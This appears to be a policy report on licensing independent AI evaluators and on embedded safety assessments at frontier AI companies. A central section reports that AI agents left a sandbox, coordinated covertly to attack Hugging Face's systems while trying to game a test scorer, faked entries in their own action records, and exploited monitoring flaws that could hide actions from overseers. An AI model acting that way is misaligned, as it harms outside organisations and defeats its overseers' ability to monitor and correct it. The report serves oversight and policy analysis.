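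The IVO then issues a finding, which can be favourable, unfavourable or that the evidence was insufficient. The third option stops a company from passing by withholding documents. The company can fix a fault and have the IVO retest the tutor, or take a technical dispute to a panel of other IVOs. The company and the designating body get the full report, and the public gets a short statement of the boundary, the result and its limits. Regulators, courts and schools decide what to do about the result.

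A tutor would need a new review whenever its underlying model was updated. Kalkar and colleagues estimate that leading developers' releases are about two months apart on average, so a tutor that always ran on the newest model could need several reviews in a school year. The designating body would periodically check the IVO's work, choosing some evaluations at random and others because they were high-stakes or had drawn credible complaints. The IVO could lose its designation for serious or repeated faults.

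### Should the system cover everyday harms?

Much of the American legislation would use outside evaluators only to prevent catastrophes. Illinois, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk on roughly that scale.

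Kalkar and colleagues argue that IVOs should also assess deployed systems and everyday harms. A hiring tool that wrongly rejected disabled applicants could hurt thousands of people without approaching either threshold. Tests of the underlying model may not reveal the problem, because it can depend on the employer's settings and on whether anyone reviews the rejections. The employer needs evidence about its own use of the tool but seldom has the developer's records. Kalkar and colleagues also worry that institutions built around frontier developers will become very good at answering those developers' questions but remain poor at answering questions from anyone else.

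Kalkar and colleagues illustrate the records problem with Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside contractor for data about its automated system. The agency failed to give the state's auditor credible, complete and timely data, which impeded later audits. A law requiring only the agency to cooperate would not have helped much if the contractor had the information. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want developers to be required to share information with IVOs that evaluate other companies' products.

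A broad mandate could require an enormous number of evaluations, because far more organisations use AI than develop frontier models and each finding applies only within its boundary. Regulators of employment, medicine and finance already oversee some uses of AI, and Kalkar and colleagues accept that a company's own tests or existing rules will sometimes be enough. Two of the four authors work at Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI products for businesses and would gain from a wider market.

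A system designed around deployment could also miss dangers inside the developer. Kalkar and colleagues allow for checks on a model before release, but they tie the need for an IVO to the context of use and don't want findings about a developer in general. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because some risks come from models it never sells. Lawmakers could adopt both approaches by giving the two jobs to different evaluators. If one small group of evaluators has to do both, lawmakers will have to choose which comes first.

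### What American lawmakers have passed and proposed

Some American measures license evaluators, while others require developers to use them. None of the enacted laws in the table does both, but the two federal proposals would.

| Measure | Status | Who is covered | What it requires | Must developers use an evaluator? | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026 | Auditors who want IVO status | A state agency must set criteria and procedures for designating IVOs | No | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
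| California AB 1405 | Enacted 9 September 2026 | Anyone who sells or conducts audits of AI systems' compliance with state law | Auditors must register and follow rules on independence | No | 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | A yearly independent audit of compliance with the law | Yes | Law: 1 January 2027; audits: 1 January 2028 |
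| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Companies that volunteer their AI systems | A pilot with up to five approved IVOs, which assess systems against state risk standards | No | Not stated |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | No company | A state commission studies whether IVOs would be useful | No | Not stated |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Very large frontier developers | An assessment every six months by an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce | Yes, if passed | Not in force |
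| Great American AI Act (House draft) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Frontier models | Audits twice a year by IVOs that CAISI has licensed | Apparently, if passed | Not in force |

The entries for Virginia and the two federal measures come from Kalkar and colleagues, who give no start date for the Virginia study or the Connecticut pilot.

### Licences that nobody has to use

California's SB 813 created the first state framework for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria and procedures by 1 January 2028. Accounts of the law often give that date as the one by which California will have certified evaluators, but the first designation may come later. The agency must consider an applicant's technical expertise, its methods of assessing risk and its independence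 from the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing IVOs, taking into account matters such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports and cybersecurity lapses.

Hiring an IVO is explicitly voluntary under the law. An early draft gave developers a strong reason to hire one, because courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Such a presumption rewards careful companies, but it also gives careless ones a good reason to look for the most lenient certifier. A later draft would have had a state commission write safety standards. Legislators dropped both ideas. Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant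 in court but does not decide the case.

LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the state Senate approved the January version of the bill by 31 votes to 7, and that no senator voted against the weaker final text.

AB 1405 is stricter. From 2029, it bars unregistered people from selling or carrying out audits of whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must display a registration number in their advertising, and the public can report misconduct. An auditor may not seek or accept a job with the audited company during the audit. Earlier drafts also barred such jobs for 12 months afterward, which would have done more to deter auditors from trying to please a future employer.

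Connecticut's pilot is smaller, but it offers companies more. Those that pass may get what Kalkar and colleagues call "evidentiary support" in civil cases, meaning that an approved IVO's finding could help a company defend itself. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) also required an outside institute to evaluate the pilot and make recommendations. That evaluation could be valuable because nobody yet knows whether companies will volunteer. An Ohio bill would also create voluntary licences but let each IVO choose which risks to assess.

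### An audit that developers cannot refuse

Illinois, by contrast, requires large developers to hire an auditor but names no public body to license auditors. California and New York already require large developers to describe how they use third parties, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a commitment developers define themselves.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting specialists in frontier AI safety. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents that the law requires developers to publish. But the developer may require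 the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework. If a developer promised to test whether a model could help someone with biological weapons and skipped the test, the auditor should notice. But the developer sets the framework's thresholds, so it could pass with undemanding ones. The auditor also does not have to run any tests on the model.

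The law does cover models that outsiders cannot otherwise access. A developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from its internal use of AI, and the developer must send the state summaries of any assessments of those risks, normally every three months. Within 30 days of receiving an audit report, the developer must also publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the report. The state gets a redacted copy too, so officials may find it hard to judge whether the redactions hide something important.

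The penalties are modest for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have the audit done, and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit with moderate access would cost $1 million or more. A developer that cared only about money could therefore save little or nothing by obeying in the first year, although publicity about the violation might hurt it more than the fine.

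Illinois developers will need auditors from 1 January 2028, the same day California's criteria are due. The first auditors may therefore have no state designation, and Illinois will have to judge their competence some other way.

The federal proposals would tie the licensing of evaluators to the legal duty to test. The FRONTIER AI Act would also have CAISI develop evaluation methods and standards, which the licensing authority could hold evaluators to. The House draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct and override some state AI laws. Neither is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER AI Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, and the House text is still a discussion draft.

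### The European route

The European Union does not license evaluators, but Article 55(1)(b) of its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models. The Act generally presumes that this group includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Illinois's threshold. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the code is not legally binding, but companies can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. They may also show compliance in another way.

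Companies that sign the code agree, under Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter, to have a model evaluated by qualified, independent outsiders as well as by their own staff. The outsiders must know the risk in question, have experience testing models, and be able to keep information secure. This requirement differs from the free access for researchers described earlier, which mainly helps companies monitor models already on the market.

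There are two exceptions to the requirement for external evaluators. As with the free access, a model about as safe as an earlier, acceptable one is exempt. A company is also exempt if it searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found no one qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The second exception is realistic in so small a field, but it lets companies skip the external check when evaluators are scarce.

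The definition of a qualified evaluator therefore matters. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, held an online workshop on how to define one on 15 July 2026. It selected 20 organisations from an open call, and experts from 19 attended. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Office proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the subject, have the skills to test for systemic risk, and be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence.

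The participants were broadly positive but had questions and concerns. They suggested clarifications to the scoring system and commented on the criteria for financial and managerial independence. The Office replied during the workshop and in a written report published on 21 October. It said the replies were its current views and might change as the field develops.

Evaluators who depend on developers for money or free use of models could find it hard to meet strict minimum scores for financial independence. If few evaluators qualify, more companies could say that they looked for one and found nobody. Lenient minimums would remove that excuse but let in evaluators whose results deserve less trust. The Office could reduce the problem by publishing a list of evaluators that meet its standard, since a company would then have to explain why it had not hired one.

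The European Commission doesn't have to rely on the companies' evaluators. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 92 of the Act also lets it evaluate a model itself, with independent experts it appoints. The Commission excluded the requirements for those experts from the July workshop, so the proposed scores apply only to evaluators that developers hire.

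### Whether there is anything to license against

Industry groups argue that licensing has come too early. BSA, which represents software companies, called California's framework "premature" in August 2026. According to Citizen Portal, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce had made the same complaint about an earlier draft of AB 1405. She warned that a registry without objective standards would promote audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust". State registration may well make bad auditors more persuasive.

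People who favour licensing accept much of this. Fathom, a group that backed SB 813, interviewed evaluators for *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that the field was "still the Wild West", with no firm standard for what counts as enough testing. He found AI agents the hardest systems to evaluate because they can encounter so many different situations.

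Kalkar and colleagues reply that a licensing authority can begin by examining an evaluator's skills, record-keeping and conflicts of interest, which it is able to check now, and require particular methods once research has validated them. Until then, an IVO would have to disclose when no reliable method existed for the question. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest testing evaluators the way forensic laboratories are tested. A laboratory might receive an unmarked simulated case among its ordinary work, and the testers would compare its answer with the correct one.

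This answers the worry that a law would lock in a test that later fails. If a law had licensed METR rather than prescribing its time horizon measure, METR could have dropped the measure when it stopped trusting the results. This answers the Chamber of Commerce less well, because a skilled and honest evaluator can still reach the wrong conclusion with an unreliable test, and the public may not read the disclosure. The government institutes' joint guidance on automated tests offers a starting point. According to the AI Security Institute, it includes recommendations for third-party evaluators, such as how to bring out a model's full ability.

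Some of the opposition is hard to reconcile with the complaint that standards are missing. BSA, for example, welcomed the removal of the provisions that would have had California write minimum standards for AI systems. If neither the state nor an established profession writes standards, the companies and the evaluators they hire probably will.

### Capture

Capture occurs when a regulator, or a licensed evaluator, comes to serve the industry it is supposed to check. Money can cause this even when evaluators have official recognition, as the credit rating agencies did before 2008. Shared opinions can also cause it. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies, and that the two groups often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. Even honest evaluators might therefore overlook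 the same things as the developer.

Licensing can make this worse if AI companies help write the licensing criteria. SB 813 requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers know how the systems work, but their employers would benefit from criteria that favoured familiar, undemanding evaluators.

Kalkar and colleagues' main remedy is to divide power among several bodies. Lawmakers would decide what needs evaluating, a standards body would set the requirements, and another body would designate the IVOs and check their work. Companies would pay into a common fund and have no say in which IVO evaluated them. IVOs could not sell advice to the companies they evaluate, and anyone with shares in a company would have to recuse themselves. Kalkar and colleagues admit they have no comparable remedy for political or ideological bias,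 which they leave to further research.

Much of this system does not exist. It would need a designating body, an administrator for the fund, organisations to certify individual evaluators, institutions to validate their methods, and an arbitrator. Each would have to compete with the evaluators to recruit people who understand AI but don't depend on AI companies. A government that built only part of the system might license evaluators without supervising them much.

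### Too few evaluators, and testing by governments

Requiring tests by law could overwhelm the field's full-time outside testers, who number a few hundred by Brundage and colleagues' estimate. If five developers each released a model every two months and each release needed an evaluation, testers would have to do 30 a year, not counting any evaluations of AI tutors or hiring tools. Evaluators might respond by working from checklists, a danger that Kalkar and colleagues also recognise.

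Supporters reply that voluntary testing partly causes the shortage. Few people will train for a profession whose clients can cancel at any time. A legal duty to test creates steady work, and the delay until 2028 or 2029 gives firms time to recruit. Small specialist firms could work together on evaluations that none of them could manage alone. Legal risk also keeps people out, since nobody knows who is liable if a system passes an evaluation and later causes harm. The immunity in the House draft would remove most of that risk, but it would also protect careless evaluators, whose main penalty would be losing their licence. The specialist insurance that Brown prefers would keep evaluators answerable for bad work.

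Governments can also test models themselves, as the British and American institutes already do. A public laboratory doesn't depend on the company for its next contract, but it competes for the same scarce staff, often at lower pay. Kalkar and colleagues warn that political changes and funding limits can weaken a government body, so they would consider placing the designating authority outside government.

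Public ownership also doesn't guarantee access, since CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand access to a model even if the developer's own evaluators found nothing wrong. Governments could test for the most dangerous capabilities themselves and leave more routine work to licensed firms. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, respondents rated IVOs combined with other checks at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms.

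## What evaluators placed inside AI companies have found

Auditors and lawmakers ask for deeper access because they expect outsiders working inside a company to find things that tests over an API would miss. Before 2026 there was little evidence on whether they would. There is now some, because evaluators have since worked inside Anthropic twice and OpenAI twice with access to internal systems or data.

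*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents.

### From the summer's incidents to the September pledges

In July 2026, OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent has to exploit a given weakness in a piece of software. Hundreds of the agents, which should have stayed inside a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), took part in an attack on Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic and Meta then had to admit that their models had also broken into other organisations' systems, after badly configured tests gave the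 models internet access.

Outside tests of finished models had not covered the containment and monitoring that failed here. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. He said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who could verify that a developer follows its stated safety practices. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

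All four engagements began before these pledges, so they show what two companies were willing to allow without having promised it publicly.

### Two reviews of internal monitoring

Developers use AI agents to write code and run experiments on their own computers, and rely on monitoring systems to flag harmful actions. A tester with only API access can't examine those systems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of its agent monitoring and security, and METR reported several previously unknown vulnerabilities. One flaw made the monitoring much less likely to cover some of the agents' work. METR called it "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

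This is good evidence for inside access, because the flaw lay in how Anthropic had set up its own live systems. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer could build a copy for remote testers, but the testers would struggle to verify that it matched the original, which keeps changing. But Anthropic's own engineers knew enough to have found the flaw themselves. One person working for three weeks on part of a system also can't tell how many flaws remain. Anthropic disclosed its break-ins after this review, and some of them had initially gone undetected.

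The second review ran from 21 July to 11 August at OpenAI, with one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get around its restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person using it. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

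The two researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, about a week after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI was already expanding it. Their findings are therefore better evidence of how well OpenAI could monitor its agents that summer than of how well it can now.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose the redacted material on their own. Some secrecy was reasonable, but a reader of the summary can't easily judge how serious the flaws were or whether it includes the worst ones. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency next time.

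### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

While that review was under way, OpenAI invited a second team to find out why its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found in six days on site. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

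- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what the agents did, in order
- how they reasoned about it
- whether they tried to conceal it
- whether they worked together
- whether the design of the test contributed, a question OpenAI added

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others.

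The incident began with tasks that can't be solved as intended, which ExploitGym's creators estimate is true of about 30 to 40% of its target programs. Agents given such tasks looked for a general way to fool the automatic scorer, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any answer they got by cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

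The agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. The faked entries the investigators found were all small trials and easy to spot.

An outside test had already revealed the tendency to cheat that lay behind the attack. In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, over an API, with access to its raw reasoning and to a version without safeguards. The model cheated enough to make METR's main measurement unreliable. But METR was testing a model on a suite of software tasks, which could hardly show what a thousand agents would do together on OpenAI's internal network. In addition, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a different model, which OpenAI called a research model not intended for production. Tests of models awaiting release would not normally include such a model.

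Return visits let the investigators correct mistakes in a way that an evaluator who receives one package of files from the developer can't. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice in August to clear up questions and fill gaps in the data. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Before the third, OpenAI ran a broader search for agents that had used the message board, which produced 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set. The investigators learned only then that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent. To check the new set, they traced 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

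The investigators talked to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but they could not question the main model, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. They also had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves. Nearly all their material came from 7 to 13 July. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The agreed scope excluded both matters, along with the causes in training, the effectiveness of safeguards and OpenAI's planned fixes. The investigation therefore explains one week in detail but can't show whether that week was exceptional.

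Three people also could not read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to accept the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident that they would have caught it. More people and more time would have helped, but more access would not have solved this problem.

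OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators could state that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI published its own 37-page account the same day. The investigators had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims.

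### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

METR has examined AI's effect on Anthropic's research both from documents and from inside the company, which allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic had written about automated research in its February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, question wording and framing. A document review like this can identify weaknesses in an argument but can't supply the missing evidence.

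From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff assessed the question again with much better access. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR calling its access to internal data "unprecedented". The data included training measurements, test scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's own forecasts. METR also interviewed employees.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* explains that this figure comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the change. It attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI, used mainly to assist human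 researchers. It saw no sign of a major bottleneck ahead.

Employees using the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This estimate may be unreliable because it comes from interviews and informal Slack polls, and METR had warned in May that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. It is also far above the measured change in overall progress. Part of that gap may be real, since a researcher who writes code much faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

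In the newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI developing its own successors), thezvi compares the evidence with and without the inside data. Public models alone were compatible with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but adding the unreleased models made that explanation untenable. The headline number rose only modestly from the figure of about 1.7 already given in a system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models. The inside data seem to have mattered more for ruling out other explanations than for changing the estimate.

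Access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and other internal data also let METR check the public version against what the company knew, which nobody could have done from published documents. METR found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

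METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In its summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledges that much of this evidence allowed several plausible interpretations and that the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. METR's own staff disagreed about some of the evidence. Anthropic's redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take one of the most consequential findings largely on trust.

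Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a serious safety argument, but a company could use it to withhold almost any evidence about its research. No outsider other than METR can tell whether Anthropic applied it too widely.

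### Seven design choices

These engagements differed in almost every respect because each company and evaluator had to work out their own terms. Charnock and colleagues identify seven matters the two sides should settle in advance.

| Choice | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of internal agents; agents' permissions and security controls; whether models behave as intended | All three as a minimum |
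| How to gather information | Systems, staff, documents | The same access as employees who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
| How long to stay | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously, with flexible reviews as a stopgap |
| When to assess | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after particular events, or unannounced | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
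| Terms | Access rights, security, independence, legal protection | Agreement on all of these beforehand |
| What to publish | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Whom to tell about serious problems | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, or a government | A named senior employee, then the board; later also a government body if other channels fail |

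None of the four engagements met this standard. The longest lasted 11 weeks, and the two reviews of monitoring covered only the first subject in any depth.

The paper also argues that embedding can be safer for the developer than remote access because it reduces the risk of stolen credentials. An evaluator who works in a locked office on a company laptop has less for attackers to steal. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys, which gave access only to public models, and had later probed its systems.

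Evaluators working in a company's office can overhear conversations or see screens that have nothing to do with their review. An employee may also tell them about a worry that management hasn't heard. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators away from unrelated work and making them wait before joining a competitor. Some American bank examiners cannot take paid work from a bank for a year after supervising it.

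Legal exposure is harder to remove. After a data breach at Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. A court could order the same for an evaluator's notes. The risk is realistic, since California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". While embedding remains voluntary, a company that lets evaluators in may create evidence against itself, a risk that a more secretive rival avoids. Charnock and colleagues think developers largely have to accept that risk, because a review that could never embarrass the company would not reassure anyone.

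### Five minimum conditions

On 18 September, six days after the pledges, the AI Evaluator Forum published the open letter mentioned earlier. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. The letter sets out five minimum conditions for credible embedding:

1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. The company doesn't own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and never makes a payment depend on the findings.
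2. The company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the board. The company may redact only to protect matters such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and only within a time limit.
4. The company doesn't retaliate over unwelcome findings, and funding arrangements assure evaluators that their money will continue.
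5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including frank one-to-one conversations with staff.

The paper and the letter overlap in content, and Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper contributed to the paper and signed the letter. The letter presents embedding as an addition to public transparency and wider access for researchers. It cites the AEF-1 standard as one example of how to make such conditions routine.

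### OpenAI's November programme

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In a post on the programme, thezvi quotes the terms that OpenAI and Apollo Research published.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Length and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
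| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful attempts | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader review of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally; about eight more weeks intended in early 2027 |
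| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

The programme meets the second condition best. The four organisations have different skills and seem well suited to their subjects. But because each examines a different subject, they will have few chances to disagree about the same evidence.

The scope is narrower than the pledges suggested. OpenAI notes that METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but the agreed study covers only one training run. thezvi objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose Amodei had given for embedding. The criticism is fair, although Apollo will test claims that matter to OpenAI's case for safety, including that models have not tried to undermine safeguards during internal use. According to ITPro's *OpenAI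 pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord. Those commitments fall far short of what Altman asked for in September.

Contact with staff clearly falls short of the fifth condition. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees at all. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack. An employee who suspects that a test missed something may therefore hesitate to tell the evaluators, who also won't come across the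 concern on Slack.

The rules on redaction are better than those for the summer's monitoring review but looser than the third condition. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would know that something was missing, though perhaps not what it was.

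The evaluators also differ a lot in what they will publish. Apollo's two reports will cover methods and limitations, including questions it could not assess. Transluce may examine models that OpenAI uses only internally but can't make its findings about them public. This restriction matters because an internal model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Goodfire's work resembles consultancy more than an audit. The programme's independence and its protection against retaliation are harder to judge from its terms, because both depend on money and on how OpenAI reacts to a bad report.

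Critics accuse OpenAI of abandoning its promise. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until the company dismissed him. He called Altman's words an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back". Nathan Calvin, another critic, considers METR's role extremely narrow but thinks the four collaborations are a reasonable first step.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the evaluators have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. According to the company, the evaluators can ask to meet employees not on the approved list, and there is a procedure for confirming what they learn informally.

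The critics are right that "employee-like access" is the wrong term, because the evaluators need permission to talk to most colleagues and can't read their messages. The programme is still a large advance on what came before. Three people spent six days each on the Hugging Face investigation, about 18 working days in total, whereas Apollo alone will have six people at OpenAI for four months.

### What Anthropic and Google have arranged

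Anthropic has come closer to its pledge. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic may redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

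METR may describe what kind of material Anthropic has removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment. OpenAI takes almost the opposite approach, using a list of approved contacts.

Anthropic does worse than OpenAI on the second condition. As of October, METR was the only evaluator at the top of Anthropic's three levels of access, so no other evaluator had the access to catch something METR overlooked. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but can publish without approval. Those at the lowest level, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

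McCandlish described METR's November report on research speed as separate from this arrangement, and work on it began earlier. Its heavy redactions therefore don't show how Anthropic will behave under the new terms. The old terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information. Another report on the same subject would be a good test of the new terms, because much of what Anthropic removed from the first, such as the analysis of bottlenecks, doesn't obviously fit the new categories.

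Google's position is less definite. The Forum's letter cites a post by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the calls for embedding evaluators. Google had already taken part in the pilot assessment that METR ran with four developers in February and March. It also signed the White House accord, which requires an external auditor but does not require the auditor to work inside the company.

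### How to tell whether inside access is worth its cost

Both reviews of monitoring found new flaws, and both teams that studied larger questions saw evidence unavailable from outside. These results make a strong case for *some* inside access. However, nobody has given the same question to an embedded team and a well-supplied remote one, so it is unclear how much more the embedded team finds.

A developer could run that comparison fairly cheaply. One team would get an API, the relevant documents and a weekly call with staff, while another would work on site for the same number of days. Neither would see the other's results until both had finished. If the remote team found most of the same problems, developers could reserve on-site access for the questions that need it. A third team of the company's own engineers would show how many of the problems only outsiders found.

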